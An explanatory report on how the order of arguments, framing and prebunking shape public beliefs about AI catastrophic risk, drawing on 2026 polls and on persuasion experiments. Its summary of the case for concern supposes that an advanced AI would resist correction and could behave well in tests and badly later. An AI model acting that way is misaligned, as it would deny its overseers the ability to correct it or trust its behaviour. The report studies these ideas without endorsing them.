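# First exposure and prebunking in public beliefs about AI catastrophic risk

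## The question and where public opinion stands

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about how likely it is, and most people hear parts of the debate at different times. One person might hear a researcher's warning months before a rebuttal, while another might read a columnist who calls the idea science fiction before hearing the warning.

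Psychologists have asked for about a century whether the order in which people hear arguments affects what they believe. For AI, the question is whether two people who hear the same arguments about catastrophic risk in opposite orders end up with different beliefs, and whether the differences last. First exposure is the first time a person encounters a substantive argument or estimate about the risk. If it affects how people judge everything they hear later, whoever reaches the public first gains influence that doesn't depend on the quality of their argument. If its effect fades within a week, order hardly matters and communicators can concentrate on content.

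### The two cases

The case for concern begins with how developers make AI systems. They train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing out its goals, and many different goals could produce the same scores. The system may therefore pursue something its makers did not intend, and they may find out only when it acts in conditions that the training did not cover. Developers can fix this fault in a weak system, but it is more serious in one that plans better than people do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interruptions, so such a system would have a reason to resist correction whatever its goal was. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that stops for six months of testing may lose ground to one that does not, and governments reason about each other in the same way. Meanwhile people hand over more work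 and more decisions to AI, perhaps until they can no longer take them back. Proponents add that people would get no second attempt after a mistake on this scale.

Sceptics answer that this argument is a long chain of guesses. If it needs five steps, and each has a 60% chance of holding given the steps before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 8% (0.6⁵), and several of the steps concern systems that nobody has built. Sceptics also expect people to keep control, because engineers choose which accounts, tools and machines a system can reach, and can test it, watch it and switch it off. They expect faults to appear first in small, recoverable forms that companies and regulators would have strong reasons to fix. Finally, they object that talk of extinction may draw effort away from job losses, fraud and surveillance, which hurt people now or soon will, and may even benefit AI companies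 by making their products sound powerful.

Proponents reply to the arithmetic that several separate routes lead to catastrophe, which raises the total chance. The disagreement about control is harder to settle. It depends largely on whether developers can anticipate failures in stronger systems from failures in today's. If they can, trial and error will probably work, as it has for other technologies, but it may not if a capable system could behave well in tests and badly later.

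A person can also believe the risk is real and still oppose a proposed remedy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that it would give China an advantage. By itself, that is an objection to a policy, and someone could hold it whether they put the risk at 1% or at 30%.

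### Terms

An order effect is a difference in final belief caused only by the order in which the same arguments arrive. In a primacy effect, the earlier message has more influence. For example, a manager who hears that a job applicant is brilliant, and then that the applicant is often late, may forgive the lateness, but might have rejected the applicant after hearing the same facts in reverse order. In a recency effect, the later message has more influence, as when a shopper listens to two salespeople praise rival washing machines and buys from the second because those points are still fresh.

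A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. A town council can describe a new bypass as making streets quieter or as destroying farmland, and both descriptions are accurate. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later numerical estimate toward it. Someone who has just seen a used car advertised at $14,000 will tend to guess a higher value for it than someone who saw it advertised at $9,000.

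Inoculation means building resistance to a later persuasive message by warning of it and refuting a weakened form of it. For example, a parent might tell a child that friends will offer a cigarette and say that one does no harm, then explain why that is wrong. Prebunking is the use of inoculation, or a similar advance warning, against misleading claims before people encounter them. A bank does this when it warns customers that fraudsters will phone, pose as bank staff and ask for a password. Someone who tries to prebunk one side of a live dispute also assumes that side's claims are false, usually on weaker grounds than the bank, which knows the fraudsters are lying.

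### Exposure, order, framing and warning

People often confuse four things that researchers need to separate: being exposed to an argument at all, being exposed to it first, seeing it in a particular frame, and being warned about it in advance. The clearest way to distinguish them is by the comparison that would isolate each one. In these comparisons, C stands for the case for concern and S for the sceptical case.

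| What varies | Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | C against no message | Hearing the case changes belief |
| Order | C then S, against S then C | Sequence changes belief |
| Frame | C with one emphasis, against C with another | Presentation changes belief |
| Advance warning | A warning and then S, against S alone | The warning changes how people respond to S |

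Only the order comparison measures the effect of first exposure. Suppose people who read C and then S end with an average estimate of 30% for AI catastrophe, while people who read S and then C end at 24%. The order effect is the first figure minus the second, or 6 percentage points. This is primacy, because C pushes estimates up and did so more when it came first. A difference of minus 6 would be recency, and zero would mean no order effect, even if both groups' estimates had changed a lot.

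Outside an experiment, the four usually occur together. Someone who hears the case for concern first may never hear the sceptical case, or may then read only what agrees with their view. They will end up with different beliefs from someone who heard the sceptical case first, but mostly because the two have heard different arguments.

### September 2026

A very large audience heard about catastrophic risk from AI at the same time in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Coxon believed that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives". Evan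 Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, but considered current models low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call.

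For anyone who had never considered the matter, this news combined a first exposure, a frame (the insider who walks out) and a number. It would be very hard to tell afterwards which of the three had influenced their views.

Within days, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Asked about the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63% at moderate or above. Landymore reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

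Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 30 September. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of Americans said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More chose human misuse (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). Many of the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned may therefore have been thinking mainly of misuse, rather than the loss of control that is central to the case for concern.

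### How much the wording matters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but the question sets a low bar, because "could potentially" is a double hedge and people can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely.

A YouGov poll found that 18% of Americans were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could have meant that this outcome was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they felt anxious about it. It therefore asked 2,444 US adults separate questions. It estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years,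 and 22% within 50 years. In daily life, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. When asked to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

Those figures are too old to describe current opinion, but they are still good evidence that wording affects answers, since the same public gave answers ranging from 4% to 46% on related questions that spring. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that the topic was new to most respondents, who may have been forming "pseudo-opinions" on the spot. The poll was probably some respondents' first exposure to the topic.

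Sampling also adds uncertainty. Roser compared only surveys that choose people at random and left out those that let volunteers sign up, as YouGov's panel does, because opt-in results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

### What has changed since 2023

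The gap between YouGov's 46% from 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% is weak evidence of growth, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently and used different samples. Polls that repeat the same question are a more reliable measure of change, and their results are mixed.

Most of the rise in general unease about AI came early. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023, then barely moved, and was 52% again in June 2026. (Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently.) Quinnipiac repeated a question across the September episode. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% did in the September poll. A month of warnings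 about extinction seems not to have changed that judgment.

Worry that AI might wipe out humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in its latest survey.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Public First found that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center has pointed out that AI divides the parties little compared with almost every other issue.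 Majorities or large minorities on each side share the worry, but the sides are drifting apart in how strongly they hold it. They still overlap a good deal on policy. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Why polls cannot settle the question

These figures don't show what caused anyone's belief. For example, the ideological trend in YouGov's numbers fits three explanations, only the first of which involves first exposure. Liberals and conservatives may have first heard of the risk from different people and kept those first impressions. They may instead have heard the same things and followed politicians they trust. Or the groups themselves may have changed, since some people who call themselves liberal in 2026 did not do so in 2023.

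In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using the tools may have made people more concerned. However, Rethink Priorities found that younger adults were more likely to see some chance of AI causing extinction, so if they also used the tools more, age could explain some or all of the gap.

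The order in which people met the arguments is even harder to recover from a survey. Pollsters do not usually record it, and people asked to remember may well get it wrong. People who met the warning first also differ from those who met the rebuttal first in the news they follow and the friends they have. To remove those differences, a researcher has to randomly assign which argument each person reads first, give everyone both, and measure belief at the end and again some weeks later.

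## When the order of arguments should and should not change a belief

Most psychologists who look for order effects compare people's reasoning with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Under this rule, two people who start with the same belief and take in the same arguments end with the same belief, regardless of the order.

### The benchmark

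Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each argument has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence in it is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To update on two arguments, the reader multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of one argument × ratio of the other

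Multiplying the odds by the same likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. Suppose two readers each start at 10% for AI catastrophe, then read an argument for the risk with a likelihood ratio of 4 and an argument against it with a ratio of 1/3, in opposite orders. The reader who sees the argument for the risk first goes from odds of 1/9 to 4/9 (31%), while the other goes from 1/9 to 1/27 (3.6%). After the second argument, both are at 4/27 (12.9%). A poll taken when each had read only one argument would find them 27 points apart, although neither had made a mistake.

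The order of arguments shouldn't change a reader's final belief, even if the reader's likelihood ratios are wrong. A reader who gives every warning too much weight will end up too worried, but equally worried in either order. Researchers can therefore test whether readers give an argument the same weight in both positions without knowing what the right weight is. This is useful because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for an argument about machines that don't exist yet.

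### Exceptions that involve no mistake

The order in which a Bayesian reads two messages doesn't affect their final belief, even when one message changes the meaning of the other, provided they eventually learn both. Suppose someone at 50% reads a claim by an author who is equally likely to be fully reliable or just guessing. The claim raises their belief to 75%. A later message reveals which kind of author it was, and their belief moves to 100% or back to 50%. If they learn about the author first, they stay at 50% until they read the claim, then either move to 100% or remain at 50%. Little and Nunnari (2025) use a similar case to show this in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*

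People often fail to reinterpret what they have already read. In one experiment (Linne, Hildebrandt et al., 2022, *Sequential information processing in persuasion*), participants read moderately strong arguments for a local traffic project. They found the arguments more convincing if they had first heard that they came from a majority rather than a minority, but the source made no difference if they learned about it afterwards. A perfect Bayesian would have weighed the arguments again, but someone who has forgotten the details cannot, and may be reasoning well with what they remember.

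Overlapping arguments can also make order look more important than it is. Suppose two articles each have a likelihood ratio of 4 when read alone, but both rest on the same survey of researchers. The first article someone reads should raise their belief from 10% to 31%, and the second should add almost nothing, because the reader has already counted the survey. Whichever article comes first will seem more persuasive, but the reader ends at 31% in either order. A reader who missed the overlap would count the survey twice and end at 64%, again in either order.

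Stopping early has a more lasting effect. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, point out that when information takes effort to process, a natural rule is to stop once one belief is strong enough. Suppose the reader who began at 10% decides that a risk below 5% deserves no more attention. After the sceptical argument this reader is at 3.6%, stops, and never reads the case for concern. If the case for concern had come first, the same reader would have reached 31%, read on and finished at 12.9%. This is not strictly an order effect, but outside the laboratory it may be one of the most common ways a first exposure has a lasting influence.

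### How the last argument can win

The best-known account of how people depart from Bayes' rule is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. The people it describes do not multiply odds. They treat their current belief as an anchor and move it up or down with each new item. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the general form of the rule:

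new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

When people judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, the strength of the evidence runs from −1 to +1, with zero as the reference point. The weight of evidence against the claim is proportional to the old belief, and the weight of evidence for it is proportional to the distance between the old belief and certainty. Hogarth and Einhorn called the result a contrast effect, which *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) summarises as a stronger belief losing more to negative information and gaining less from positive information.

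A reader who starts at 0.5 and responds fully to evidence might meet two equally strong arguments, one of +0.6 and one of −0.6. If the positive argument comes first, it raises the belief to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the negative one then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The later argument has more influence in both orders, which is a recency effect. A Bayesian who had moved from 0.5 to 0.8 would return to exactly 0.5 after an equal and opposite argument, but this reader overshoots to 0.32.

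With full sensitivity, the gap between the final beliefs under the two orders equals the product of the two arguments' strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. Order effects should therefore be large when opposing arguments are strong and very small when they are weak. Two arguments on the same side should produce no order effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect for conflicting evidence, which was larger when the items were further apart.

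A medical study provides a rough check on the arithmetic. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) reports that 315 physicians estimated the chance that a patient had an infection, starting from an average of 0.67. In the group that saw the patient's history and examination first, the average rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after the laboratory results. In the group that saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59. If each group's first step sets the strength of that evidence, the belief-adjustment model gives final averages of 0.51 and 0.63, while Bayes' rule gives about 0.58 for both. The belief-adjustment model matches the first group and misses the second by 4 points. Bayes' rule misses the first group by 7 points and the second by about 1, and it cannot produce any gap between them.

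Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people revise their belief step by step, either because someone asks for their opinion after each item or because the material is too complicated to combine all at once. Their model predicts primacy when a series is short and simple and people give a single judgment at the end, because they anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest. Long series also push toward primacy, because people tire and respond less to each new item. If the reader in the example above were only half as sensitive to the later argument, the final beliefs would be 0.56 with the positive argument first and 0.44 with the negative one first.

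Recency can also arise without a contrast effect. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows that people who give too little weight to their previous belief each time they update favour recent evidence, because each update further reduces the weight of older evidence. People who only give too little weight to each new item don't show this pattern.

### How the first argument can win

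Rabin and Schrag built a model in which a single flaw produces primacy. A person starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely, then receives a series of signals, each pointing to the true hypothesis with the same fixed probability. They update by Bayes' rule, except that when a signal conflicts with the hypothesis they currently favour, they have a probability q of misreading it as support. They never misread a signal that agrees with them, and they don't know that they misread anything. If q is 0, the person is an ordinary Bayesian, and if q is 1, they always favour the hypothesis that the first signal supported.

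Let A be the claim that AI poses a serious catastrophic risk and B the claim that it does not. Suppose that signals are 70% accurate and q is 0.5. A signal for A raises a reader's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.7. When a signal for B follows, half of readers read it correctly and return to 0.5. The other half misread it as another signal for A and rise to about 0.84. The average belief in A is then about 0.67. If the signal for B comes first, the average is about 0.33. In both cases readers have received one signal for each side, but on average they lean toward whichever came first.

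More evidence doesn't necessarily fix the problem. With these values, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives readers a 19% chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong answer, even if signals keep arriving forever. Most of that risk comes from readers whose first signal was misleading. The equations imply that these readers have a 57% chance of permanent error, compared with 3% for readers whose first signal was correct. A Bayesian would eventually find the truth in both cases.

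Permanent error is possible only if people misread signals often enough. When signals are 70% accurate, the misreading rate q has to exceed about 0.29. Weaker evidence makes permanent error more likely. With q at 0.5, its probability is 2% when signals are 90% accurate and 34% when they are 60% accurate. This is a reason to take the model seriously for AI catastrophe, where most of the evidence is indirect and few events could settle the question soon.

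People do misread evidence in this way. Rabin and Schrag describe an experiment by Darley and Gross in which students watched a video of a nine-year-old girl in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Students who saw only this video put her reading level at grade 4.29 on average if the neighbourhood was well-off and 3.90 if it was poor. Other students also watched a second video, the same for everyone, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success. Their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. In a study by Plous, closer to the subject of AI risk, supporters and opponents of nuclear technology read identical material about the Three Mile Island accident and a false military alert. Afterwards, 54% of the supporters were more pro-nuclear and 45% of the opponents were more anti-nuclear. These two groups already differed, so they may have read the material differently for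 reasons unrelated to their current belief. Darley and Gross avoided that problem by creating the first impression themselves.

Both experiments used ambiguous material. Rabin and Schrag expect less bias where feedback is objective, such as the answers to a multiple-choice test. Linne and colleagues similarly predict that people interpret later information to fit their first impression if they can, but that when the contradiction is too obvious, the later information pushes them in the opposite direction. An article that says AI systems "sometimes behave unexpectedly" is much easier to misread than one headed "Why AI will not kill us".

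### An experiment built on order

Little and Nunnari used the order of endorsements and arguments to look for motivated reasoning, in which people process information so as to reach the conclusion they want. Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, because a Democrat who likes a policy more after Democrats endorse it may be acting from loyalty or may have learned that the party usually backs policies they like. Loyalty can bias how someone reads an argument only if they already know which side each party is on, so if loyalty is the cause, an endorsement should have more effect when it comes before the argument.

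Researchers recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans online and asked each about six real state ballot propositions, including Colorado's 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting. Every proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short reason for or against the proposition. The researchers randomized whether the endorsements or the reason came first, and participants said before and after how likely they were to vote for the measure.

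Endorsement by a participant's own party raised final support by about 12 points compared with endorsement by the other party. A favourable reason raised it by 5.5 points compared with an unfavourable one. The position of the endorsement made no clear difference. Endorsements had 0.8 points less effect when they came first, with a standard error of 0.9, and Little and Nunnari could rule out early endorsements having an advantage of more than about 1 point.

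In their other experiment, the researchers left out the parties and gave people a side to defend. Another 1,500 participants each considered three of the propositions, read four short pieces of information about each, and wrote an argument for or against it, with a bonus if the argument was persuasive. The researchers randomised both the side participants defended and whether they learned it before or after reading. People who learned their side after reading still moved toward the position they had defended, and the two sides ended up 7.1 points apart. The gap was 11.8 points among people who knew their side from the start. The extra 4.7 points (standard error 1.3) are an order effect.

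Participants also reported their belief after each piece of information, which helps show where the effect came from. While reading the same mix of material, people who knew they would argue in favour moved about 2 points toward the proposition, relative to people who knew they would argue against it. That is roughly half of the order effect, although Little and Nunnari had not planned this analysis in advance. They found no statistically significant difference in what people remembered. Some of the rest of the effect may have arisen because people who knew their side early shifted twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument.

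These results suggest that a first exposure to arguments about AI risk influences people more if they take a side at once, perhaps by posting about it or joining a campaign, than if they only read. The evidence is indirect, because the propositions tested were fairly neutral and few participants probably had much at stake.

The null result in the party experiment is also much stronger evidence against motivated reasoning than against recency. For someone at 50%, the measured effects correspond to strengths of about 0.12 for an endorsement and 0.05 for a reason. The belief-adjustment model multiplies these, so it predicts a recency effect well under 1 point, which the experiment could not detect. The result counts against frequent misreading of the kind Rabin and Schrag describe, at least among undecided readers, but the reasons were short and plainly for or against, so there was little to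 misread.

### Observations that would separate the models

The table compares three kinds of reader who all start with 0.50 confidence in the claim that AI poses a serious catastrophic risk. A single argument for the claim raises each reader's confidence from 0.50 to 0.70, and a single argument against it lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30. The belief-adjustment reader updates step by step with full sensitivity, and the misreading reader has q = 0.5.

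| Reader | For, then against | Against, then for | Response to the later argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.50 | Everyone returns to 0.50 |
| Belief adjustment | 0.42 | 0.58 | Everyone moves past 0.50 |
| Misreading | 0.67 on average | 0.33 on average | Half return to 0.50, half become surer of their first view |

The final averages alone are not enough to identify the cause of primacy, because belief adjustment can also produce it when attention fades. Individual answers are more informative. If people misread opposing arguments, a substantial share of them should become more convinced of their original view after reading the other side, and should describe the opposing article as supporting that view. If their attention has only faded, they should move toward the opposing view, but not far enough.

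Individual answers also help researchers avoid being misled by an average. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, asked participants to infer a hidden state from four signals and to report their belief after each. Order affected the beliefs of only a quarter to a third of them. In that minority, beliefs were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting signal came last. An average order effect of 10 points in a study of AI risk could therefore mean that everyone shifted by 10 points, or that a quarter of people shifted by 40.

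Researchers could also vary when they ask participants about their beliefs. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency among people who answer a question between the two articles, because the question encourages them to update step by step. Among people who answer only at the end, it predicts primacy if the articles are short and simple. Misreading should produce primacy in both groups, and the effect should shrink if each article opens with a blunt statement of its conclusion. If the order effect appears when participants are free to stop reading but not when they have to finish both articles, early stopping is the likelier cause.

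## Experiments on whether the first or the last argument wins

Some experiments have found an advantage for the first argument (primacy), others for the last (recency), and often there is neither. The results look less contradictory when one considers how long people waited between the two messages and what they did in the meantime.

### The law of primacy

The American psychologist Frederick Lund announced a "law of primacy in persuasion" in *The Psychology of Belief* (1925). Lund gave students a written case for one side of a question, such as whether protective tariffs were good policy, and then a case for the other side. Their final beliefs were closer to the side they had read first.

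Later experiments did not support Lund's law of primacy. Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale University published a set of them in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated Lund's design and found no consistent advantage for the first message. They suspected that the classroom setting had produced Lund's result. Students often assume that teachers endorse whatever they hand out, so they may have accepted the first text and distrusted the second for contradicting it.

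Other experiments in the book produced primacy, but under narrower conditions. Abraham Luchins gave people two paragraphs about a boy called Jim, who behaves sociably in one and avoids company in the other. Of those who read the sociable paragraph first, 78% judged Jim friendly, compared with 18% of those who read it second. The effect shrank or reversed when Luchins warned people about first impressions or gave them unrelated work between the paragraphs.

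To study commitment, Hovland, Enid Campbell and Timothy Brock asked students for an opinion after they had read one side of an issue, and told some of them that their answers would appear in print. Those students changed their opinions less after reading the other side than students who had answered anonymously. Little and Nunnari's experiment on assigned sides suggests a similar effect.

### What forgetting does

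Norman Miller and Donald Campbell wondered whether ordinary forgetting could explain why some experimenters found primacy and others recency. For *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), they edited the record of a damages trial into two blocks, one with all the plaintiff's material and one with all the defendant's. People heard the two blocks either back to back or a week apart, then gave their opinion of the case either immediately or a week later.

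| Gap between the two sides | Delay before giving an opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear order effect |

The explanation is that the first message has a small, lasting advantage and that memories fade quickly at first, then slowly. Some invented numbers show how this produces all four results. Suppose each message has a force of 100 when fresh. People absorb the first message slightly better, so it falls to 60 after one week and 52 after two, while the second falls to 45 after one week. With no delays, the messages are level at 100. If people hear both together and answer a week later, the first leads by 60 to 45. If they hear them a week apart and answer right after the second, the second leads by 100 to 60. With both delays, the first is barely ahead, at 52 to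 45.

The timing of a survey can therefore determine which effect a researcher sees. Someone who read a warning about AI in September and a rebuttal in November, then answered a poll the next day, matches the third row of the table. The rebuttal would probably appear more persuasive in that poll than in one a month later, even if the person read nothing else about AI in between.

### People who think harder

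Everyone forgets, but some people's first opinions last longer than others'. Psychologists have often tried to explain this by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They suggest that people who think hard about the first message form a firm opinion and use it to find fault with the second, while people who skim both messages go along with whichever is fresher. In a 1990 study of mock jurors by Saul Kassin and colleagues, jurors high in need for cognition leaned toward the interpretation of the evidence they had heard first, and those low in it leaned toward the last.

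Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener got a similar result in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (1994) by changing people's motivation instead of measuring a trait. Students read opposing messages about a proposal such as compulsory final-year examinations. The views of those who believed the proposal would affect them personally ended closer to the first message, while the others' views ended closer to the last.

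Later findings made need for cognition look less reliable as an explanation. Richard Petty and colleagues reported in 2001 that the pattern held only when readers could see that the arguments came in two opposing blocks. When the same arguments ran together without a visible break, people high in need for cognition showed less primacy than people low in it. A 2016 study that also measured verbal ability found that order effects varied with verbal ability instead.

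People who enjoy thinking also tend to have better verbal skills, so researchers who measure only one of these traits can easily credit it with the effect of the other. Haugtvedt and Wegener avoided this problem by assigning personal relevance at random, so their result is better evidence that effort matters than any correlation with a questionnaire score. It is less clear whether the people who show primacy are those who want to think about an argument or those who are good at following it.

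### Opposing frames ten days apart

Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied political opinion over a longer period in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). They recruited 1,302 people for an experiment on the Patriot Act, the law that expanded US government surveillance powers after the 11 September 2001 attacks. One frame presented the law as a defence against terrorism and the other as a threat to civil liberties. Participants read one frame, then the opposing one about ten days later, and rated their support for the law on a 7-point scale. A control group that read neither frame averaged 4.38.

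The researchers also changed how people read the statements. Some participants rated the wording of each statement, which kept them busy with style. Their final support for the law followed the last frame, at 4.84 if that frame favoured the law and 3.94 if it opposed it. Other participants evaluated each statement as they read it. Their support followed the first frame, at 4.84 if it favoured the law and 3.95 if it opposed it. People who read without special instructions showed neither effect.

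Both groups saw the same pair of frames with the same gap between them, so the difference must come from what they did while reading. Chong and Druckman argue that people who evaluate as they read store a summary judgment, which they still remember ten days later when they have forgotten the details. People who attend to the wording store only the details, and when those fade, they have little to weigh against the new frame.

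Researchers call an opinion that lasts and resists change a strong attitude. They measure strength by, for example, asking how certain people are or how important the issue is to them. Strength differs from extremity, because a person can be quite sure that a law deserves moderate support.

The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people revise their opinion step by step, but the participants who evaluated each statement in turn showed primacy. The model represents a person's opinion but not how firmly they hold it. This omission may not matter when the second message arrives a minute after the first, but it seems to matter a great deal when the gap is ten days.

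The uninstructed group probably best represents ordinary readers, and it showed no order effect. But Chong and Druckman found recency effects more often on a less familiar subject, limits on urban sprawl. People who first read that the limits would preserve open space, and later that they would raise housing costs, came to oppose them. The exceptions were again people who had formed strong opinions after the first frame.

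### What people read in between

In most of these experiments, participants receive no relevant information between the first message and the last, but people outside a laboratory can look things up. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) tested whether being able to do so changes the result, using the question of whether the US government should provide health insurance for everyone.

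They recruited 547 students and other adults for four sessions, each a week apart. The favourable frame stressed inequality in access to care, and the unfavourable frame stressed cost. People in a separate test had rated the two about equally effective (5.82 and 6.07 on a 7-point scale), so neither should have won simply by being the better argument. In the main comparison, participants read two articles with one frame in the first session and two with the opposing frame in the fourth. The researchers then varied the two sessions in the middle:

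- One group read eight articles on unrelated subjects, such as 3-D films, in each session.
- Another group read four new articles repeating the first frame, plus four unrelated ones, in each session.
- A third group had 15 minutes in each session to browse 35 articles and could read as many or as few as they liked. Four of the 35 used the favourable health care frame and four the unfavourable one.

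When participants read nothing relevant in between, their opinions flipped. Support fell from 5.43 to 4.47 among those who began with the favourable frame and rose from 3.75 to 5.35 among those who began with the unfavourable one. The control group stayed at about 4.9. People who read both frames together in the first session also stayed close to that level, so the arguments cancelled out.

The result reversed when people could choose which articles to read. Average support fell only from 5.56 to 5.19 among those who saw the favourable frame first, and rose only from 3.74 to 3.95 among those who saw the unfavourable frame first. Repeating the first frame had much the same effect, with final averages of 5.40 and 3.82 respectively.

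The table compares these results with those for the Patriot Act. Positive order effects mean primacy and negative ones recency.

| Experiment and condition | Favourable frame first | Unfavourable frame first | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, rated the wording | 3.94 | 4.84 | −0.90 |
| Patriot Act, evaluated each statement | 4.84 | 3.95 | +0.89 |
| Health care, nothing relevant in between | 4.47 | 5.35 | −0.88 |
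| Health care, free choice of articles | 5.19 | 3.95 | +1.24 |
| Health care, first frame repeated | 5.40 | 3.82 | +1.58 |

Forgetting explains part of the recency effect in the third row. If people had completely forgotten the first frame after three weeks, their final scores should have matched those of people who had just read the last frame alone, roughly 5.4 for the favourable frame and 3.8 for the unfavourable one. People who read the favourable frame last finished at 5.35, as if the cost argument had almost no remaining effect. Those who read the unfavourable frame last finished at 4.47, well above 3.8, so the inequality argument seems to have lasted better. A single experiment can't show why, but saying that the first message fades is clearly too simple as a general rule.

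Among people with free choice, only those who began with the unfavourable frame ended with an average clearly different from the control group's. Those who began with the favourable frame had a final average of 5.19, which was not significantly above the control group's 4.95. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, so the size of the primacy effect is uncertain even though the contrast with the captive group is large.

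"First" also has a limited meaning here, because the experiment tested the first message in a new sequence, not the first exposure of people who knew nothing about the subject. The experiment ran between November 2010 and February 2011, within a year of one of the most intense debates about health care in American history. *The New York Times* published about 5 articles a week on the reform in its main news section during the study, down from about 16 a week in the same months a year earlier. Participants had already heard a lot about the issue before the experiment began, which researchers call pretreatment.

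### Selective reading

Druckman and colleagues recorded which articles people opened, and these choices suggest how the first frame kept its influence. The table gives the number of favourable health care articles people read minus the number of unfavourable ones, so zero means they read equal numbers of each.

| Frame in the first session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +1.09 | +0.95 |
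| Unfavourable | −0.70 | −0.84 |
| Both | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Neither | −0.07 | +0.02 |

In the proposed mechanism, the first article shifts a person's opinion, which then guides which headlines they click. The titles in this experiment made each article's topic and slant clear. Reading more articles on the same side makes the person more certain, and they find the opposing articles unconvincing when they eventually reach them.

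The experiment supports most of these steps. Random assignment means that the first frame caused the difference in reading. Certainty rose from about 3.3 to between 4.2 and 4.4 among people who began with one frame and then browsed, but hardly changed among those who then read only unrelated articles. People who browsed, or who saw the first frame repeated, also rated the final articles as less effective than the control group rated theirs. Those who read only unrelated articles in between gave the opposing articles normal ratings, even though they had started with the same frame.

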